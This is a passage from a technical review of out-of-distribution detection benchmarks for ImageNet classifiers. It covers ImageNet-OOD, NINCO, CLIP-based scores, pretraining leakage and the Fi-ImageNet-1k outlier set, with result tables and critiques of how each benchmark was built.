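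Finally, they looked at the 1,000 images whose ResNet-50 features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K's validation images. They dropped the class "aqualung" because nearly all of its pictures show a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet-1K class in a distant part of WordNet. The finished dataset has 637 classes and 31,807 images.

ImageNet-OOD is probably less clean than NINCO. Its final review took six hours, or less than 0.7 seconds per image, although *Fi-ImageNet-1k* describes both datasets as checked image by image. Yang and colleagues drew 50 images from each of the 637 classes they kept, or 31,850 in total, and apparently removed only 43 of them. Choosing classes carefully should avoid much of the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in random ImageNet-21K classes, but the final list still includes "fishbowl", whose pictures may well show goldfish, and "tank engine", which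 is usually a steam locomotive. Goldfish and steam locomotives are ImageNet-1K classes.

### Drawings of known things and photographs of new ones

ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings and other renditions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, so a detector of new classes should accept them and flag ImageNet-OOD.

To compare the two fairly, Yang and colleagues measured how far each image lies from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on PASS, a collection of photographs with no people in them. They divided each dataset into 100 groups of images at similar distances and measured how well a ResNet-50 could separate each group from ImageNet-1K. More distant groups were easier to detect, but at similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct flagged ImageNet-R more readily than ImageNet-OOD.

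They then fitted a line to each dataset:

$$\text{AUROC}=\alpha+\beta\cdot\text{distance}$$

For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for $\alpha$ was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals were also separate for ViM and ReAct, but they overlapped for MSP.

The size of that difference is hard to interpret because $\alpha$ is the predicted AUROC at a distance of zero and the lines may have different slopes. A ResNet-50 also mislabels most of ImageNet-R, so some of the low scores reflect the model's failure to recognise the object.

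Another measurement avoids this second problem by counting only images that the classifier labels correctly. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly labelled images it also rejected.

| Score | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| MaxLogit | 17.8% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
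| ViM | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |

On ordinary photographs, the four scores are within 5 points of each other. On the drawings in ImageNet-R and the damaged photographs in ImageNet-C, the newer scores reject far more images that the classifier recognised. This fits the large losses in OpenOOD v1.5's full-spectrum test.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph of an ostrich. All the scores they tried ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. When they zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked it as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. But the figure fell to 83.7% for the energy score, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct. This is only one photograph, so it doesn't show how common such drops are.

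### Detectors on untrained networks

A network with random parameters has learned no classes, so there are no known classes for a detector to separate from new ones. Yang and colleagues argue that a detector on such a network should score about 50% regardless of the outliers. They tested this with five untrained ResNet-50s and seven detectors.

The detectors tended to flag blurred ImageNet-C photographs as anomalous, but they scored noisy photographs and most of ImageNet-R as more normal than ordinary ImageNet-1K images. They stayed close to 50% only on ImageNet-OOD. Two other convolutional networks, DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50, gave broadly the same results, except for ViM on DenseNet.

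This is good evidence that ImageNet-OOD has no simple visual signature that random filters can pick up. It doesn't rule out subtler differences, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* warns that some covariate shift may remain.

The test is weaker evidence about the detectors, because blurring changes the output of almost any function of the pixels, trained or not. The detectors also score ImageNet-R as too normal on an untrained network but too anomalous on a trained one, so trained networks' response to drawings must come largely from training.

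### Where ViM's advantage disappears

The main comparison used 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives mean AUROCs for separating ordinary ImageNet-1K images from two outlier sets. ASH-B is a version of ASH, and Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and the classifier's weights for each class.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
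| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ViM beats MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but only matches it on ImageNet-OOD. ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues report that the largest gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD is 0.7 points, from MaxLogit. In their own figures, Max-Cosine beats MSP by 0.9 points, though that is still a very small gain.

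To explain the difference, the ImageNet-OOD paper examines the images on which the detectors disagree most with MSP. ViM tends to flag images that look like textures, and ASH-B flags images that look like text. Such images seem to be more common in OpenImage-O, so part of the gain there may come from their appearance.

However, the two outlier sets also differ in subject matter. ImageNet-OOD draws its classes from siblings of the ID classes, while OpenImage-O covers all kinds of subjects. ViM's advantage could therefore disappear on ImageNet-OOD because its classes are more similar to the ID classes, even if the source of the pictures made no difference. Newer methods also gained little on near outliers in OpenOOD v1.5, even though these include NINCO's photographs from outside ImageNet. One could test this explanation with ImageNet-21K classes that are far from every ID class, or with Flickr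 photographs of the 637 classes.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, come closest to separating changes in meaning from changes in appearance. They learned a transformation that splits CLIP's image features into a half for each. The meaning half classifies 67.5% of ImageNet-1K correctly, the appearance half 7.3%, and the full features 70.1%. They then sorted ImageNet-21K's images into eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, by their distance from ImageNet-1K in each half. They did the same with computer-generated pictures in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass.

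The table shows how much a ResNet-50's AUROC changes, in points, with each additional level.

| Score | Meaning, photographs | Appearance, photographs | Meaning, generated | Appearance, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |

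On photographs, the detectors respond mainly to meaning, and an unusual appearance makes outliers slightly harder to detect. Strong artistic styles have the opposite effect, and Mahalanobis responds to them about as much as to meaning. Yang and colleagues claim broadly that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. These results suggest that the claim holds for drawings, sculptures and heavy damage, but not for ordinary variation between photographs.

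Much of Yang and colleagues' evidence comes from the detectors ViM, ReAct and the energy score, which Long and colleagues did not test. Also, a one-level change in appearance is not necessarily as large as a one-level change in meaning.

### New classes or the classifier's own mistakes

So far, the aim has been new-class detection, in which a detector should accept every image of a known class. In failure detection, it should reject every image that the classifier labels wrongly, even if the image belongs to a known class. The two aims differ on images like the second one below.

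| Image | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, labelled "laptop" | accept | accept |
| Laptop, labelled "notebook" | accept | reject |
| Capacitor, with any label | reject | reject |

With ImageNet-1K as the normal set and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, MaxLogit is 0.7 points better than MSP at new-class detection and 2.8 points worse at failure detection. Both tests use the same outliers, so the difference must come from the ImageNet-1K images that the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the groups separately.

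| Comparison | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled ID images against outliers | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Mislabelled ID images against outliers | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Correctly labelled against mislabelled ID images | 86.4% | 77.7% |
| New-class detection overall | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| Failure detection overall | 86.9% | 84.1% |

MaxLogit is no better at separating outliers from images that the classifier labels correctly. Its advantage is that it gives higher scores to ID images that the classifier mislabels. This is expected, since MaxLogit stays high when two similar classes fit an image equally well, and those are often the images that a classifier mislabels.

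The overall results follow from how many images are in each group. Write $A(u,v)$ for the AUROC between groups $u$ and $v$. The classifiers label roughly 78% of ID images correctly, so

$$\text{new-class AUROC}\approx0.78\,A(\text{correct},\text{OOD})+0.22\,A(\text{mislabelled},\text{OOD})$$

Switching from MSP to MaxLogit loses about 0.5 points on the first term and gains about 1.6 on the second, for a net gain of about 1 point. In failure detection, the 11,000 or so mislabelled ID images join the 31,807 outliers as things to reject:

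$$\text{failure AUROC}\approx0.74\,A(\text{correct},\text{OOD})+0.26\,A(\text{correct},\text{mislabelled})$$

Here MaxLogit loses on both terms, by about 0.4 and 2.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the measured difference.

Yang and colleagues attribute MaxLogit's gain to ignoring the classifier's mistakes rather than detecting outliers. That is accurate, but the gain is useful to someone who only wants to find new classes, because a laptop mislabelled "notebook" still belongs to a known class. MSP is better for withholding unreliable answers, since it beat all eight other detectors at failure detection on every dataset that Yang and colleagues tried.

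Images with several objects cause much of the overlap between known and new classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested ImageNet-1K images that annotators had given more than one label. Logit-based scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with AUROCs of only about 60%.

Some users also want a warning when appearance changes, and a detector that reacts to appearance is useful to them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a system running at night, where the objects are familiar but the system is likely to make more mistakes.

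### What ImageNet-OOD leaves out

Removing organisms left ImageNet-OOD with no animals except people. WordNet counts people as organisms, but the published list still has nine kinds of person, including nurse, astronaut and beekeeper. It also has fruits and vegetables such as mulberry and asparagus. About 400 of ImageNet-1K's classes are animals, and no outlier in the dataset closely resembles any of them. A detector could therefore do well without being able to tell a new breed of dog from a known one. Hendrycks and colleagues found that MaxLogit was close to chance on the animals in Species, which suggests that telling new animals from known ones is one of the hardest parts of the problem.

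The common-ancestor rule makes the meaning of "new" depend on WordNet. By the usual definition, a cat is an outlier for a classifier of dogs and vehicles because neither label fits. The rule excludes cats because the classifier might have learned a broader category, but nobody checked what the classifiers had learned. If an editor added a level to WordNet, the set of outliers could change even if the pictures and the classifier stayed the same.

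Long and colleagues regard any sharp boundary as arbitrary, like the number of grains that make a heap, so they use levels of shift instead of a list of accepted classes. Their approach depends on similarity as measured by CLIP rather than on WordNet.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Yang and colleagues' main comparison used only convolutional networks, but Li and colleagues repeated part of it with 14 models, including vision transformers. The table gives FPR95. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels on a very large image collection.

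| Model | MSP, ImageNet-OOD | MaxLogit, ImageNet-OOD | MSP, Textures | MaxLogit, Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| Small ViT | 79.7% | 80.3% | 67.2% | 57.9% |
| Large ConvNeXt V2 | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Large ViT, CLIP | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| Largest DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

For the first four models, MaxLogit is clearly better than MSP on Textures but no better on ImageNet-OOD, so the original pattern isn't limited to convolutional networks. With the largest DINOv2, however, MaxLogit beats MSP by 11.4 points on ImageNet-OOD.

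Li and colleagues also found that neither ViM nor the sum of MSP and Mahalanobis consistently beat either score alone on ImageNet-OOD. To see how much better a detector could do, they trained a linear classifier on features of both ID images and outliers. Even with the largest DINOv2, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. For the ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K, most of the gap between Mahalanobis and this classifier came from features that don't help to identify the outliers. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised Mahalanobis by over 10 points on average. But choosing these directions requires examples of the outliers, and the best ones for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

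Newer scores have made small gains. Using CLIP with no further training, Liang and colleagues measured AUROCs on ImageNet-OOD of 78.3% for a score equivalent to MSP, 78.7% for MaxLogit and 80.3% for their own LogitGap. LogitGap's 2-point lead over the MSP-equivalent score is larger than any lead that Yang and colleagues found.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), higher accuracy did not reliably bring better detection either. The paper compared 56 ResNet-50s and four ViTs, all trained only on ImageNet-1K but with different methods, and averaged their detection results over 21 detectors and eight outlier sets.

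The highest scores on ImageNet-OOD come from *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, which reports the best of 21 detectors for each model. EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 96.2% and an FPR95 of 18.8% with NECO, a score based on the geometry of an image's features. A ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 64.1%. Yang and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 79.2% for a ResNet-50 with MSP, so newer detectors may have improved more than the other retests suggest. However, picking the best of 21 detectors inflates the 2026 figure, as it does on NINCO, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* gives no MSP result on ImageNet-OOD for comparison.

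The improvement from ResNet-50 to EVA02-L is much larger than any gain from a new score. However, EVA02-L and four of the other seven models were trained on ImageNet-21K's labels, and all of ImageNet-OOD's outliers come from ImageNet-21K. The best AUROC among the three models not trained on those labels was 91.5%.

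## Models that met the outlier classes in pretraining

EVA02-L's lead on ImageNet-OOD may be partly due to pretraining exposure, meaning that a model's earlier training included images or labels of the classes that later serve as outliers. The same problem is harder to check for in models that learn from web pages, such as CLIP.

| Exposure | What the training data contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
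| Same images | the test photograph or a near copy of it | an ImageNet-21K picture that reappears in ImageNet-OOD |
| Same labelled classes | other photographs with the outlier's label | ImageNet-21K's "fur seal" pictures, before a test on fur seals |
| Same concepts in captions | pictures whose captions mention the outlier | a shop's photograph with the caption "food processor, 2 litres" |

Searching for similar image features can find copies, and comparing class lists can find most shared labels. Overlap in captions is harder to check because OpenAI has not published the captioned images it used to train CLIP.

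### CLIP on ImageNet-30

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network that produce vectors of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of a picture and its caption, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The trained model can then compare any picture with any phrase, including phrases that describe a normal class.

Liznerski and colleagues used two phrases per test. For ambulances these are "a photo of a ambulance", from a fixed template, and "a photo of something". If $c_1$ is the image's cosine with the first phrase and $c_2$ its cosine with the second, the anomaly score is

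$$s(x)=\frac{e^{100c_2}}{e^{100c_1}+e^{100c_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{100(c_1-c_2)}}$$

An ambulance image with cosines of 0.28 and 0.22 gets an anomaly score of 0.002, while a strawberry image with cosines of 0.16 and 0.21 gets 0.993. The detector works without example images of ambulances or the names of anomalies.

The table shows mean AUROCs for one class against the rest. The classifier in the second column is the plain one Ruff and colleagues used on ImageNet-30.

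| Dataset | Classifier trained with outliers | CLIP, no further training | CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-30 | 97.7% | 99.88% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| 200 bird species | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| 47 textures | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

Each ImageNet-30 run has 290,000 pairs of a normal image and an anomaly. With an AUROC of 99.88%, CLIP scores the normal image as more anomalous in about 350 of them.

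This setting is usually called "zero-shot", which means only that CLIP was not trained on the benchmark. CLIP still gets the name of the normal class, and its training captions almost certainly mentioned ambulances and strawberries many times. The original one-class test measured whether a method could learn a concept from unlabelled examples. CLIP only has to match a picture to a word from its training, which is easier. A factory could not write a useful prompt for a normal part that has only a serial number.

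Liznerski and colleagues left three methods out of the ImageNet-30 comparison because those methods start from networks pretrained on ImageNet. They kept CLIP, citing a check by its developers that found overlap between training and test data made little difference to average performance. That check looked for duplicate images, so it doesn't rule out that CLIP benefited from the captions in its training data.

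The same doubt applies to other one-class results. *MOODv2* (2024) reports an AUROC of 98.20% in its one-class tests, but notes that every method it compared was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, which may have affected some methods more than others.

### From "fur seal" to "sea lion"

The ImageNet-21K classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested classified most of NINCO's Galápagos fur seal photographs as fur seals and mistook only 6% for sea lions.

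Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K replaces the 21K output layer with one for 1,000 classes, which include "sea lion" but not "fur seal". Training then adjusts the rest of the network to separate those 1,000 classes, but doesn't reward it for keeping fur seals apart from sea lions. The fine-tuned ViT with the Mahalanobis score was the best detector in the study, but it accepted 98% of the fur seals as normal. Pretraining on a class evidently doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it as an outlier.

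Exposure to outlier classes in pretraining seems to help across many classes. Li and colleagues, who had retested MSP and MaxLogit on ImageNet-OOD, also plotted MSP's AUROC against accuracy for 54 models. Among the most accurate, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K show a sudden jump in AUROC with almost no change in accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the jump to the outliers' presence in the pretraining data but don't report its size. A model pretrained on the full collection has also very likely trained on the test photographs, so the jump mixes the effect of exposure to the images with that of exposure to their labels.

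NINCO's photographs come almost entirely from other sources, which leaves mainly the labels. Of its 64 classes, 55 match an ImageNet-21K class and nine don't. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested seven kinds of network both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Averaging their figures over the seven pairs gives these FPR95s:

| Score | Matching classes, ImageNet-1K only | Matching classes, pretrained on 21K | Other classes, ImageNet-1K only | Other classes, pretrained on 21K |
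|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68.9% | 55.0% | 72.5% | 65.4% |
| MaxLogit | 70.8% | 47.7% | 73.0% | 59.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 60.6% | 47.3% | 56.5% | 42.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 67.8% | 54.3% | 61.7% | 40.4% |

Pretraining helps with both groups. If exposure to the labels explained the gain, the gain should be larger for the matching classes. It is larger by about 7 points with MSP and 10 with MaxLogit. But the two gains are almost equal with relative Mahalanobis, and with Mahalanobis the gain is larger for the classes that ImageNet-21K lacks. Nine classes are too few to be conclusive, and they may differ from the others in difficulty. Still, most of the benefit probably comes from generally better features. A cleaner estimate would need two pretraining runs, one that excludes the outlier classes and one that excludes the same number of other classes.

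In *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) compared 296 ViTs on NINCO. With MaxLogit, a model's FPR95 followed its accuracy fairly closely, whatever its pretraining. Mahalanobis gave the lowest values in the study, below 30%, but only with ImageNet-21K pretraining. Some of these ImageNet-21K models reached about 40% before fine-tuning, and no CLIP-pretrained or ImageNet-1K-only model matched that with any detection score.

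CLIP's much larger training set brought no such advantage. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, Müller and Hein's CLIP models often had an FPR95 above 90% with feature-based scores. Two other fine-tuned CLIP models in Bitterwolf and colleagues' study had FPR95s of 53% and 56% with the Mahalanobis score, so performance depends heavily on the details of training.

### The same photographs, with and without labels

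Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, come closer to isolating the effect of labels. They took four ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet-1K, one with labels and three with self-supervised methods (BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2). They froze each network and trained a new final layer on CIFAR-10. They then used MSP to detect two kinds of outlier: ImageNet-30 pictures, whose classes were in the pretraining data, and small scene photographs unlike that data.

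| Pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, scenes | AUROC, ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 90.7% | 90.3% | 95.8% |
| BYOL | 92.2% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| SwAV | 91.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% |
| MoCo v2 | 90.4% | 87.6% | 69.4% |

The networks are within 4 points of each other on the scenes, but on the ImageNet-30 pictures, the network trained on their labels leads by 10 to 26 points. Miyai and colleagues explain that training with labels groups the pictures of each class into a tight cluster, which is likely to stay clear of the regions that the new final layer assigns to CIFAR-10 classes. Without labels, the pictures are more scattered, and some land inside those regions.

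A version of CLIP put through the same procedure had an AUROC of only 61.1% on the ImageNet-30 pictures, although CLIP with text prompts had nearly solved the ImageNet-30 benchmark. What a model has learned about a concept helps it detect anomalies only if the anomaly score uses that information.

The self-supervised features do contain useful information. When Miyai and colleagues replaced MSP with the distance to the nearest normal images, MoCo v2's AUROC rose from 69.4% to 100.0%. That gain exaggerates the effect, because they enlarged CIFAR-10's images from 32 to 224 pixels and a detector can probably pick up the blur. With ordinary food photographs as the normal set, replacing MSP with distance still raised AUROC from 68.7% to 99.8%.

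### Concept matching and negative labels

ImageNet-30 runs need only one class name at a time. For all of ImageNet-1K, the standard CLIP score is maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues introduced in 2022. It compares the image with the names of all $K$ normal classes. If $c_k$ is the cosine with the $k$-th name and $\tau$ is a constant, then

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{c_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{c_j/\tau}}$$

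Liang and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as MSP, with cosines in place of logits, so it has the same weakness with similar classes.

NegLabel, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds words for things outside the normal set. It takes them from a large vocabulary and keeps those whose meaning is far from the normal class names. If $n_m$ is the image's cosine with the $m$-th of these $M$ negative labels, the basic score is the share of the total that goes to normal names:

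$$s_{\text{Neg}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{c_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{c_k/\tau}+\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{n_m/\tau}}$$

Suppose that "microwave", "toaster" and "dishwasher" are the only normal classes and $\tau=0.01$. A photograph of a food processor has cosines of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20 with them, so its MCM score is 0.67. Its NegLabel score depends on which word is on the negative list:

| Negative label | Cosine with the photograph | NegLabel score |
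|---|---|---|
| "glacier" | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| "blender" | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| "food processor" | 0.29 | 0.001 |

An unrelated word does nothing here, a related word helps a lot, and the exact name almost settles the question.

Long word lists can easily include the exact names of outlier classes. Every ImageNet-21K class is a WordNet entry, so a vocabulary drawn from WordNet could name any outlier class in ImageNet-OOD or the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The Textures classes are ordinary adjectives such as "striped". NegLabel favors words far from the normal classes, which probably removes some close names, such as "food processor", but leaves names of scenery and textures. Scores on the common far outlier sets may therefore increase the most.

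### Fair knowledge or leakage

The argument for allowing such a list is that a user could have it too. Anyone can download a dictionary before deployment and choose words from it without seeing outlier images or knowing anything about the test. People also recognise an unfamiliar item on a list partly by knowing what else it might be. For example, a park ranger who has to report sea lions can do so more reliably if they know the term "fur seal". On this view, the detector has to notice that none of the normal labels fits, and it can know the alternatives when it does so.

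Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* that some methods that describe outliers in words may identify the test outliers directly instead of inferring that they are unfamiliar. This leakage would inflate their scores. They also state that in outlier exposure with images, the auxiliary classes must not overlap with the test outliers. Negative labels are a kind of outlier exposure in words, and drawing them from a general dictionary doesn't follow that rule.

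A method can legitimately use a list of names fixed in advance from a general vocabulary, but its score then applies only to outliers that the vocabulary covers. Using the benchmark's own class names, as in the CIFAR and NINCO experiments, measures how well CLIP performs when it is given the correct names. Reporting separate results for outlier classes whose names are on the list and those whose names are not would show how much a method depends on having the names.

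This is harder to judge with EOE, a method that asks a language model for things that look like each normal class. The survey gives the example of asking for three categories that resemble a horse. This covers the close relatives that NegLabel tends to leave out, but builders of near-outlier benchmarks also choose close relatives.

### Copied photographs

Exposure to the same images is easier to measure. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) searched for copies by comparing CLIP features. It counted two images as identical if their cosine similarity was at least 0.98, and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98.

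By this measure, 789 of ImageNet-1K's validation images (1.58%) have an identical copy in the training set, and another 1.78% have a near copy. The count of identical copies is close to the 797 that Kisel and colleagues found with a pixel comparison. All but 11 of the 789 images have a different label in the training set. A ResNet-50 labels 80.4% of the whole validation set correctly, but only 29.2% of the images with conflicting labels. It labels all 11 images with matching labels correctly. The network has apparently memorized the training labels, which lowers its measured accuracy on the images with conflicting labels.

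Ramos and colleagues also found copies or near copies of 4.64% of ImageNet's test images in LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. They tested an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION, and its accuracy was 67.7% on the 2,281 validation images with near copies and 53.5% on the rest. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since pictures that circulate widely on the web could also be clearer or more typical. Whatever the cause, the near copies raise overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

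These measurements are of classification, but they give a rough bound for outlier detection. Suppose 4.64% of the normal images have copies in the training data, and a detector would otherwise have an AUROC of 80% on them. Even if the copies let the detector rank all of those images perfectly, its overall AUROC would rise by only $0.0464\times20\approx0.9$ points, so copies of normal photographs are a small problem. The bound doesn't apply to ImageNet-OOD with an ImageNet-21K model, where nearly every outlier may have been in the training data.

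### Slides, satellites and the meaning of "unseen"

The survey by Li and colleagues proposes replacing pictures of everyday objects with specialised images, such as the CAMELYON pathology slides or the EuroSAT satellite images. CLIP was presumably trained on far fewer of these, and captions on the web rarely describe them in detail. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) moved in this direction in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They considered the usual benchmarks saturated and built three harder ones, including one from real-world datasets. Recent CLIP-based detectors struggled on all three to varying degrees, and none was consistently the best. Researchers have been slow to move away from the usual benchmarks, however. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, still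 tests mainly on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

Even in a specialised subject, the classes may not be new to the model. CAMELYON and EuroSAT are public, so web-scale training data may include them. In medicine, users may also prefer a model trained for the field. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes models designed for pathology, radiology and eye images, and their training data may well have included the diagnoses that serve as outliers.

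A low score on specialised images is also hard to interpret. CLIP had an AUROC of 59.0% on handwritten digits, which are hardly new to a model trained on the web. Its prompts or features suited the digits badly, and the same could happen with tissue slides.

For a model like CLIP, "unseen class" can safely mean a class missing from the list of normal labels. Such classes are useful for testing whether the model can detect that no listed label fits. If the training data is private, outsiders can't verify the stronger claim that a class was absent from all earlier training.

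The best candidates for that stronger test are classes that could not have appeared in the training data, such as a product released later or a species that nobody had yet photographed. New photographs of familiar classes are not enough. Ramos and colleagues note that CLIP's developers found no overlap with ObjectNet, which was made after they had gathered their training data, but ObjectNet shows ordinary household objects of kinds that were already in that data.

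## Fi-ImageNet-1k: outliers found among ImageNet's mislabelled images

ImageNet-OOD takes its outliers from ImageNet-21K, but ImageNet-1K's own validation set also contains some. For example, one image labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that fits none of the 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) turns 655 such images into a benchmark. The ImageNet team found and checked these images in the same way as the normal ones, so a detector can't easily pick them out by their source. The best classifier trained on ImageNet-1K's labels accepts 64.4% of them as normal, and the best image-text model accepts about 51%.

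Mistakes like the barb arose because ImageNet's workers checked one label at a time without knowing the other classes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) that these workers were likely to accept anything similar to the intended object, since non-experts can't reliably distinguish classes such as ImageNet-1K's 24 terrier breeds.

### From 2,597 candidates to 655 outliers

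The candidates come from ReImageNet, the new validation labels by Volkov and colleagues. Their annotators could mark an image as "None of ImageNet classes" or "Not sure", with instructions to choose "Not sure" if they had any doubt. Rozumnyi and colleagues then had other annotators review all 2,597 images with either mark. For each image, the reviewers saw the original label and four other pieces of evidence:

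- a description by the language model GPT-5.4, which could choose one of the 1,000 classes or name something else
- the results of a reverse image search
- the ImageNet-1K classes that an image-text model ranked closest to the picture
- the classes to which the earlier annotators had often moved images with the same original label

The review had three stages:

1. Two annotators judge each image independently. They call it an outlier only if they can name the object and see nothing from an ImageNet-1K class anywhere in the picture. Otherwise they call it ID or ambiguous.
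2. If the two agree, their verdict is final.
3. If they disagree, a third annotator joins them and they review the image together. Unless all three agree, the image counts as ambiguous.

| Earlier mark | Candidates | Outlier | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of ImageNet classes | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Not sure | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Of the images that the earlier annotators had confidently placed outside ImageNet-1K, 42% turned out to show one of its classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues returned the 962 ID images to the normal set and excluded the 980 ambiguous ones, which left 48,365 normal images. They don't report how often the first two annotators agreed, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 655 verdicts are.

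The review also lowers the estimated share of validation images that show no ImageNet-1K object. This estimate had already been falling. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) put it at about 5% for a set of 625 classes, the dataset's page, *ReImageNet*, gives 4.7%, and Volkov and colleagues report 3.8%. If only the 655 outliers and some of the ambiguous images qualify, the share is between 1.3% and 3.3%. It could be higher if the earlier annotators wrongly assigned other outliers to a class.

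The 655 images show 522 different things, and 58% are labelled as an animal class. The annotators flagged 358 images as close siblings of their original class, such as a tayra (a relative of the weasel) labelled "weasel" and a concert tuba labelled "French horn". The other 297 include a cloudy sky labelled "wool" and a small waterfall labelled "valley".

### What the classifiers accept

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on each classifier. The table shows five of the classifiers, with the best detector chosen separately for FPR95 and AUROC.

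| Model | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, best detector | AUROC, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8% | 80.2% | 74.2% |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 78.3% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 77.3% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| EVA02-L | 70.5% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2% | 64.4% | 81.0% |

For EVA02-L, the best of the 21 detectors improves on MSP by only 5.5 points. None of the 22 additional classifiers tested did better than 64.4%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped in all seven pairs of otherwise similar models, but it lowered FPR95 by only 4.7 points on average.

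To compare benchmarks, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L on 14 earlier outlier sets, again using the best detector for each set and metric. The "clean images" are those that Bitterwolf and colleagues kept after auditing 11 sets.

| Test set | Outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 11,800 | 11.9% | 97.0% |
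| Clean images from 11 sets | 2,715 | 12.2% | 97.4% |
| C-OOD | 10,350 | 13.8% | 96.6% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| Places | 10,000 | 25.3% | 94.6% |
| SSB-easy | 50,000 | 30.0% | 92.1% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | 92.7% |
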